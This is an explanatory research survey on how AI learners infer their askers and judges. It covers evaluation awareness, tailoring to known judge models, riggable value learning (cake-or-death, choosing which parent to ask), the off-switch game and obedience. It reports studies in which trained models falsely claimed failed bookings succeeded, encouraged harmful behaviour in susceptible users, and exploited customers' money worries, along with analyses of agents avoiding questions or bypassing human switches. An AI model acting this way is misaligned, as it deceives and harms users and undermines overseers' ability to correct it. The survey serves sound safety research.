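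A model's answers change less when it must infer what someone wants from their role alone than when the person states an opinion. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, had seven models rate transcripts of school lessons. The asker was either the teacher in the transcript, who would presumably like a high rating, or a coach assessing the lesson. The asker's role changed the average rating by at most 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, and 11 of the 21 comparisons in the main results were not statistically significant. When the asker instead stated a high or low rating of their own, which left the model much less to infer, GPT-5's average rating differed by as much as 2.82 points between the two.

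### When the asker or judge is another model

A model's teacher may be another model, and each family of models has its own habits of writing and reasoning. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines interlocutor awareness as the ability to recognise and adapt to a conversation partner. The researchers showed models a single response and asked which of five families had produced it. They scored the answers using F1, which combines how many of a family's texts a model finds with how often it is right when it names that family, with 1 as a perfect score.

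Models scored 0.13–0.37 on texts from their own family and usually close to zero on texts from others, although several did better at recognising GPT. These scores don't justify Choi and colleagues' description of recognition within a family as reliable, because a model that always named its own family would score 0.33 if the five families were equally common. Familiarity seemed to help. Models were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about newer ones.

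The evidence is stronger when researchers reveal the other model's identity. In one experiment, a model answered the same question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answer and once without being told. The judge then picked the better answer. In 19 of 25 pairings of writer and judge, the answer written for a known judge won more often than it lost. Claude's answers for known judges won between 1.75 and 3.76 times as often as they lost, but DeepSeek's did worse with three of the five judges.

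Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that models exploit the preferences of a known judge. But naming the judge may have made the models write more carefully in general. Giving some of them the wrong name would help separate the two explanations, because it should make tailoring less effective without affecting general care. Tailoring can also help the recipient. When a model knew which model it was explaining a mathematics problem to, weaker recipients solved up to 10% more problems.

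### Recognising a test

A model can also infer that it is being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Some of the clues are the same ones that suggest who is asking. The multiple-choice format led Törnberg and Schimmel's models to imagine a researcher, and a researcher with a questionnaire is probably running a study. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Claude mentioned a possible test most often, in 4.0% of trials, when estimating its chance of solving exam questions from a well-known AI benchmark.

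The user's job can be a much stronger clue. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude memory files about invented employees of AI companies, some of whom tested Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these people, Claude's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 48% of responses. Its confidence in its own actions also fell by 3.82 points on average, but by only 1.70 with reasoning switched off. For well-known people in AI, 80–83% of the effect remained without reasoning. The effect of a job description therefore seems to depend largely on what the model writes in its reasoning, while the effect of a familiar name mostly doesn't.

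Counting mentions of a test is an imperfect measure. Zhong and colleagues checked their automated judge by hand and estimated that about 73% of the reasoning it had flagged actually mentioned a test. Most of the mistakes they examined came from words like "score" in the grading task, where Claude was the evaluator. Counting also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing so.

Developers now treat the problem as a reason for caution about their own safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. It warns that finding no failures in alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider these results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its scores may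 reflect only how it behaves in tests.

### Adapting to people and trying to please them

A model can adapt to an asker without trying to achieve anything. During training it may have learned which answers usually go with which kinds of people, much as it learned which words go together. By contrast, a model trying to win approval should focus especially on the evaluators whose approval matters most to it, such as the reward model that scores it in training.

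In *When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, Hoffend tested whether a model would favour reward models over other evaluators. Researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Hoffend told the model that its evaluators preferred a certain feature, such as bullet points or mentions of historical figures, and that they were reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model didn't favour reward models in this test. Its responses had the preferred feature 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 responses in each group.

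This is only weak evidence against strategic behaviour. Hoffend estimates that the experiment could have missed differences smaller than 4–5 percentage points, and it tested a single, unusual model. The code has no condition without a stated preference, so the experiment can't show how many responses would have had the feature anyway. For example, the code counted any response with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. The prompt also stated the preference, so the model didn't have to infer it.

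Hoffend suggests a better test, in which evaluators want conflicting things and the model has to choose between them. Researchers can also train a model further so that it expects its grader to reward one thing and its users to want another.

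## Choosing whether, what and whom to ask when the answer is foreseen

A language model that infers what someone wants to hear can use that inference in its reply. A learner that chooses its own questions can also use it earlier, to decide whether to ask, how to word the question and whom to ask. By Good's theorem, if an ideal reasoner wants only information from an answer and asking uses no resources, getting the answer can't lower its expected utility. But an answer may also determine what the learner will value, and then the learner can gain by not asking.

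Paul Christiano illustrates this with a robot that has to deliver an item from a shop. The robot is 60% sure that the user wants the item at home and 40% sure that they want it at the office. It pursues whichever goal best explains the user's behaviour so far, so it sets off for the user's home. Its route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees it heading for the wrong place, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

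Under the robot's present goal, delivering to the home is worth 1 and delivering to the office is worth 0. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so that route is worth 0.6. A detour that avoids the user is worth 1 before any penalty for taking it, so the robot will accept a penalty of up to 0.4. The user would prefer the route past the restaurant because the item would then always reach the right place, whereas with the detour it does so only 60% of the time.

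The robot takes the detour because it knows it would obey the user. If it ignored protests, it would have a different reason to avoid the restaurant, since the user might switch it off. Averaging the two goals also favors the detour. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the detour is worth 0.6 and the route past the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Christiano suggests two solutions. The robot could learn what the user thinks of its methods as well as its destinations. Like an approval-directed agent, it would then keep to its route, because the user would object to the robot avoiding them. Alternatively, the robot's goal could stay fixed as "deliver the item where the user wants it", and the robot would treat the address as an ordinary fact to find out. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 and the detour 0.6, so the robot has a reason to look for the user. Christiano thinks both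 approaches are viable and the problem is not a serious obstacle. However, the fixed goal works only if the robot correctly connects the user's answers to that goal.

### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how that connection can fail. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should bake people cakes and a 50% chance that it should kill them. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, each death is worth 1 if killing is right, and the other outcome is worth nothing. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it may ask its programmer which is right, without penalty, and it will treat the answer as final.

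The agent has to allow for two uncertainties, about what will happen and about which values are correct. Armstrong's formula for the value of an act *a* is

Σ P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × [Σ P(*C*(*u*) | *w*) × *u*(*w*)].

The outer sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, given the evidence *e* and the act. There are three worlds here: the agent asks and hears "cake", asks and hears "death", or doesn't ask. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions *u*, and *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct one.

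The naive version of the problem arises when a designer replaces P(*C*(*u*) | *w*) with the agent's present probability, P(*C*(*u*) | *e*, *a*). If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which at even odds are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and hears "cake", it bakes a cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present values. If it hears "death", it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5. Like the delivery robot, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, so it avoids learning better ones.

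The original formula corrects this by scoring each world with the values that are correct in that world. A cake counts for 1 after the programmer has said "cake", and three deaths count for 3 after the programmer has said "death". Asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

In the sophisticated version, the agent uses the original formula but has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, nobody has answered, so its values are still evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and it kills three people although it knows the programmer would have chosen cake.

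*Cake, or death!* traces the fault to how the agent's values respond to evidence. Hearing "cake" raises the agent's probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 1, but predicting that answer with certainty leaves it at 0.5. If the prediction also counted as evidence, the agent would already give cake a probability of 1 and place no value on three deaths. It would bake a cake whether or not it asked, so both options would be worth 1 and it would have no reason to avoid the question.

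The flawed agent becomes less willing to ask as its forecasts improve. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the answer "cake". Asking is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3, or 3 − 2*q*, while not asking is always worth 1.5. The agent therefore asks only if *q* is below 0.75. At *q* = 0.9, asking is worth 1.2, so it doesn't ask. If its values followed its forecast, a cake would be worth 0.9 and three deaths 0.3, so asking, still worth 1.2, would gain it 0.3.

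The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, and it foresaw the answer "cake", asking would raise its expected score from 1.5 to 3. It would therefore give up almost 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knew.

One commenter on the blog post found the sophisticated version puzzling, because an agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" seems to have all the evidence it needs. The disagreement was about what a "world" contains. If it contains only what actually happens, a world in which the agent doesn't ask has no answer to learn from. If it also includes what the programmer would say if asked, the agent can learn from that, and the problem seems to disappear.

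An agent with this fault also has a reason to influence the answer it gets. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask each question, ask when people are tired, or word questions ambiguously or suggestively. If it generalises from simple cases, it could also ask about whichever case leads to the rule it prefers. For example, people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. A payments assistant with the same fault might hold a doubtful invoice until late on a Friday, when the manager approves things quickly.

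### Conservation applied to values

To rule this out, Armstrong applies conservation of expected evidence to values. For every act *a* and every utility function *u*,

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*)).

Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects on average to give *u* afterwards must equal the probability it gives *u* now. An answer can still change its values completely. If the agent gives *u* a probability of 1/2, an answer can move that to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers the two equally likely. But if the agent is certain it would hear "cake", a probability of 1/2 violates the condition, because asking would be certain to raise it to 1.

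The condition misses some statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of another, and will find out which is the easy one just before it acts. If it thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It then learns that a reliable source, if asked, will say "the right option is the hard one". After hearing this, it would make a single item, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. If it expected to hear that the right option is the easy one, it would strongly prefer to ask, because it would then make three items, worth 3 in total.

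In both cases the probability that cake is right stays at 0.5, so the agent satisfies the condition. What changes is the link between its values and a fact. Once the source has spoken, the agent knows that if cake is easy, cake is wrong. Armstrong's stronger condition therefore has to hold given any fact *h*:

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*).

An agent that satisfies this condition and foresees the statement will already assume that the hard option is right. Not asking is then also worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

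Armstrong doesn't know how to design such an agent in general and suspects the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful. Rewarding the agent for learning its values doesn't fully solve the problem. The agent might then avoid someone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because that person's answer would leave it less sure of its values.

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent with several teachers can also influence what it learns by choosing which one to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function, which scores possible courses of events, while already trying to maximise it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child who adopts that goal receives a reward of 10, while one who adopts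 the goal of becoming a doctor receives 1.

The rule "do what the parent says" is the same throughout, but whether following it amounts to learning depends on the child's prior beliefs.

| The child's prior | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
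| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but the child can't tell in advance which way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career, as the child knows | Riggable |

To define these terms, let *h* be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, μ the environment it is in, and *R* a reward function. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its conclusions could come from learning about the environment alone:

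P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*),

with the sum running over the possible environments. The agent's actions may affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which reward function belongs to μ. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent may end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can shift that average, the process is riggable.

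With four equally likely combinations, the average is half the banker's reward function and half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It isn't uninfluenceable, because that would require each environment to have a single right career. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of banking, and asking the father makes the child certain of medicine. Since this environment is still possible after either answer, both careers would have to be the single right one in it, which is a contradiction.

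The riggable child knows what each parent will say and asks the mother. It will do so even if asking her lowers its reward by 1, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Asking the mother then gives less reward by both of the standards the child might adopt, with 9 instead of 10 by the banker's and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. The child accepts this loss to end up with the easier standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

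An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the reward functions for white and black victories, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Mixed statements exploit the same weakness, in that the probability of each reward function stays at one half while its connection to the side the agent plays is reversed.

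Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. In the example of the child with four combinations, the construction assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's to the environment where both parents say "banker". Where the parents disagree, it assigns an equal mixture of the two rewards. After the mother says "banker", these average out to the banker's reward alone. The two processes have the same best policies, so the theorem does not protect against the chess player's trick. It shows that the agent's behaviour is consistent with learning some fact about the environment, but not that its teachers care about that fact.

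### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing this by using an answer the agent can't affect. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function they write down and put in an envelope. If they wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If they will write it in an hour, the agent can get to the envelope first and write its own. They could instead tell the agent to maximise the reward function they would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written.

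For any learning process, the designers can choose a default policy, such as "go and ask the mother", and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. The agent may then do something else, and uses whatever it knows to work out what it would have learned by following the default.

The researchers compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one in a small simulated grid. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the score. A standard agent that hasn't asked anyone remains evenly split between the two goals. The table gives the score of each agent's best policy, with the mother's answer counted as correct.

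| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
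| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent wastes steps asking for an answer it could have predicted, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking them for the same reason, as in the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. The counterfactual agent acts on the answer it predicts in both cases, and asks only when it doesn't know what the mother would say.

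The counterfactual agent was bound to do well by this measure because the researchers defined the correct goal as the one its default policy would reveal. If the mother is wrong about the child's career, the agent will pursue the wrong one. The fix removes the agent's motive to steer the answer, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes or the agent's errors in predicting the answer.

Designers also have to settle in advance what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so someone who wants to be able to change an agent's learning process later may have to accept that the agent can influence the change.

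### Would a proper Bayesian have this problem?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a learner that reasons correctly can't rig its own learning. He was discussing assistance games, in which a person knows a reward function, a machine doesn't, and both try to maximise it. The reward function exists before the machine acts, so the machine can only discover it. The machine's best policy must therefore respect conservation of expected evidence, so a policy that rigs the learning can't be the best one. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a 2020 blog post, quotes this argument and replies to it.

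On Shah's account, rigging requires a system in which one part estimates the goal by a fixed rule and another part chooses actions and has information that the estimator lacks. The agent in the sophisticated cake-or-death problem fits this description because its model of the world includes the programmer's answer but its values don't take that answer into account. If designers optimise both parts together, the part that acts can't have information that the estimator lacks.

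The argument is sound if there is a true reward function that the machine can't affect, and if the machine uses everything it knows to estimate it. Having a prior and an update rule doesn't guarantee either. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, gives the example of a coin on a rock. You think heads and tails are equally likely, and you will update when you look at the coin in an hour, but you could also turn it over. An agent is in the same position if it starts at even odds between cake and death, then believes whatever the programmer says, and can influence the programmer.

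A learning process designed for accuracy may still be riggable. The post describes two guards, one of whom always lies. If an agent immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is uninfluenceable and counts as learning in the strict sense, but the agent may well learn the wrong thing. Suppose instead that the agent investigates until it is certain which guard is truthful, and only then asks and believes that guard. The agent can rig this process. If it is nearly certain that the truthful guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating before it is certain, or force the guard to say "death" first.

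A consistent Bayesian machine can also go wrong by assuming that the person knows the true reward function. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of someone who would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being given some. A machine that treats both answers as accurate reports of one fixed reward function has to find a function that fits both. It might conclude that the person values heroin if they receive it before being asked, and then administer it without asking. Conservation of expected evidence holds throughout, so the error comes from the machine's assumptions about how what people say relates to what they want.

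Shah agreed that such assumptions can be dangerous but replied that the original point was narrower. An optimal policy doesn't rig learning relative to the game's prior, though a bad prior or update rule can still cause harm in other ways. The post's author accepted that they had misread the argument, but the two still differ in emphasis. Shah treats rigging as solved within the game, while the author thinks most of the difficulty is in specifying a game where it is solved.

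A machine may have an incentive to influence its teacher even when its goal is fixed and it is guaranteed to condition correctly. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change this goal, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from influencing which goal it learns, but doesn't protect the teacher unless that goal does.

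### Learning which users to please

Language models trained on user ratings are more like the agent that counts smiles than the one that avoids asking. Training always rewards a good rating, and some users give good ratings for bad advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to distinguish these users from others.

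Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, was trained further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model read a short description of each user, which portrayed the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. It did the same in a version that didn't describe them as gullible, so it could use other cues.

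With 2% susceptible users, standard tests didn't detect the change, as the trained model scored no differently from the original on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Adding general safety data improved the benchmark scores but didn't prevent the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

In another setting, the model had to book something with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. This also avoided poor ratings, by changing what users were rating.

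Reinforcing well-rated replies was enough to produce this behavior, so the model need not have planned it. When the researchers asked the model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but this reasoning may not reflect how it chose the reply. The ratings came from a language model following instructions about what each user likes, so the experiment shows what happens if some users rate this way, but not how many do.

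Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the experiment with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. In the therapy setting, this gap tended to be smaller in larger models (rank correlation with size −0.84). It tended to be larger in larger models when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time (+0.81), and for flattery of users' political views (+0.72).

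The therapy prompts told the model that it was a therapist and that the user was vulnerable. In the other two settings, the model had to infer from the user's writing who was looking for validation or firmly attached to an ideology. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting in steps to test whether this mattered. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models thus seem better at responding protectively to an explicit warning and at exploiting a hint. The study covered only 11 fairly small models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

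Safety training made a clear difference in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which reinforces only behaviour that the model already produces fairly often. The models' behaviour before training poorly predicted their behaviour afterwards, since three of them started with no gap and ended up far apart.

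Models can also exploit what a user has disclosed without any training on that user's feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards an option the model didn't recommend on its own. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

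Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Across the nine open models, the instruction increased the use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money worries than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were slightly less exposed than those who said they did. The researchers measured only what the assistants wrote, not whether it would have persuaded anyone.

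The behaviour isn't inevitable, but newer models can still show it. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% when the instruction was explicit, but was less likely to use a customer's money worries as leverage than to use a customer's statement that money was no problem. The newest Gemini model tested showed some of the largest effects, at 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries.

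## Whether a learner that foresees a correction still accepts it

A learner that avoids asking a question can still be corrected. Suppose the manager has a button that stops any payment, and the payments assistant is almost sure that the next payment is sound. The assistant could announce the payment and give the manager time to press the button, pay at once, or disable the button before paying. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced this choice to a game with one robot, one person and one proposed action.

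### The off-switch game

The action is worth *U* to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Only the person knows *U*, but the robot wants whatever is best for the person. The robot moves first, and the table gives the result of each choice.

| Robot's choice | If the person allows the action | If the person presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the person | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
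| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action if *U* is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. A robot that decides alone has only its average estimate to go on, so its best choice is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The gain from waiting for the person's decision is never negative, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either above or below zero, however confident it is. Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on *U*. Waiting to see whether lightning hit the switch would never help, because lightning would stop good and bad actions alike.

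Suppose the action is worth +10 if all is well and −20 if something is wrong, and the robot gives the bad case a probability of 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring is worth 9, because the person stops the action in the bad case, so deferring gains 2. If the robot gives the bad case a probability of only 0.001, acting at once is worth 9.97 and deferring is worth 9.99, so deferring gains 0.02.

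The game assumes that waiting carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the first robot should still wait, but the second does better by acting at once. As with the threshold for asking, this does no harm if its forecast is right. If the true probability is 0.1, the robot avoids 50 in waiting penalties over 1,000 such actions, but about 100 of them go wrong and lose 2,000 in total. The robot's mistaken forecast leads it to skip the person's check, which was meant to catch such mistakes.

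Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what the person wants. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot can't pick a good action to propose.

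### People who sometimes press the wrong button

A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To model less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows an action worth *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, the person allows 88% of the actions worth +10 and 2% of those worth −20. The robot that gives the bad case a probability of 0.1 should still wait, because waiting is worth 7.89 and acting at once is worth 7. For the robot that puts it at 0.001, waiting is worth only 8.80, compared with 9.97 for acting at once. It expects to lose more from good actions the person wrongly stops than it gains from bad ones the person rightly stops.

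If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as *U* rises, and *C* is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were unrelated to *U*, and the first is what it gains because they do depend on *U*. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the gain. Once the robot is certain of *U*, it gains nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and it loses by deferring to one who sometimes does.

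Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any pattern of human error. The choice then depends on five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The robot should defer rather than act at once if the expected harm the person prevents is greater than the expected benefit the person blocks. In the example with +10 and −20, suppose the person errs equally often in both cases. If the robot gives the bad case a probability of 0.1, it should defer to anyone with an error rate below about 18%. If it gives the bad case a probability of 0.001, the person's error rate must be below 0.2%.

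A more confident learner needs a more accurate teacher before it will defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the user, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and waiting for an answer that is always right is worth 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The answer might be wrong because of a bad phone line, or because the user is lying or self-deceived about what they want.

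Neth's assistant satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and would be willing to hear the answer. But deferring also removes the option of booking the hotel after a "no". At an error rate of 2%, a "no" leaves the assistant about 84% sure that the user doesn't want the hotel. Booking still has a positive expected value, because the user would lose little from an unwanted booking and gain a lot from a wanted one. The assistant would therefore book the hotel whatever the answer, and a binding "no" would only prevent a booking that it expects to be worthwhile.

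Neth accepts that an assistant with reasonable prior beliefs ought to ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes about what people want. If deference depends on the assistant's prior beliefs, the designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also doubts that advanced systems will always value information. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it, and so may one that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

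In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns from a person's stated preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The person can't always tell similar options apart. As in the original off-switch game, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what the person wants.

### When the robot and the person know different things

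In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. In practice, the assistant may have seen an account number that the manager hasn't, while the manager may know about a dispute with the supplier. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) shows that when each has information the other lacks, a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

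In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has written a program that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
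| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which program it has. On version 1.0 the average result of running the program is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to 1.75. Skipping the question is worthwhile because only the assistant knows when it has the older program, which can do little harm.

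Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the assistant's best policy is always to wait. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant should run one of its two programs without asking and wait before running the other. The person can then infer from the wait which program it is and make finer decisions about it, which raises the average result from 1 to 1.33. A limited channel for messages can reduce deference in a similar way. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, at least one best policy is always to wait.

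Garber and colleagues argue that these policies are a concern even though they are best for the person by the payoffs in the table, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. If it does, a policy that bypasses the person to maximize the payoff also bypasses their objections about what was left out.

### Obedience declines with learning

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but a robot that learns from people's orders becomes less uncertain with every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how this affects obedience, the probability that the robot does what it is told. In the paper's simulation, a person repeatedly orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its value depends on how much the person cares about each one. The person sometimes orders an action that isn't the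 best. The robot infers from the orders how much the person cares about each feature, then takes the action it estimates is best.

Obedience falls as the robot learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available. If a manager's decisions are right 90% of the time, an assistant that learned this way would end up following those decisions and overriding the rest. This is an improvement if the assistant's model of the manager is correct. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and does better unless the person makes no mistakes. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

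The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose the manager rejects some payments because the company is short of cash, but the assistant's model doesn't include cash. The assistant will treat these rejections as human error and learn to override them. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but eventually learned the right weights. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

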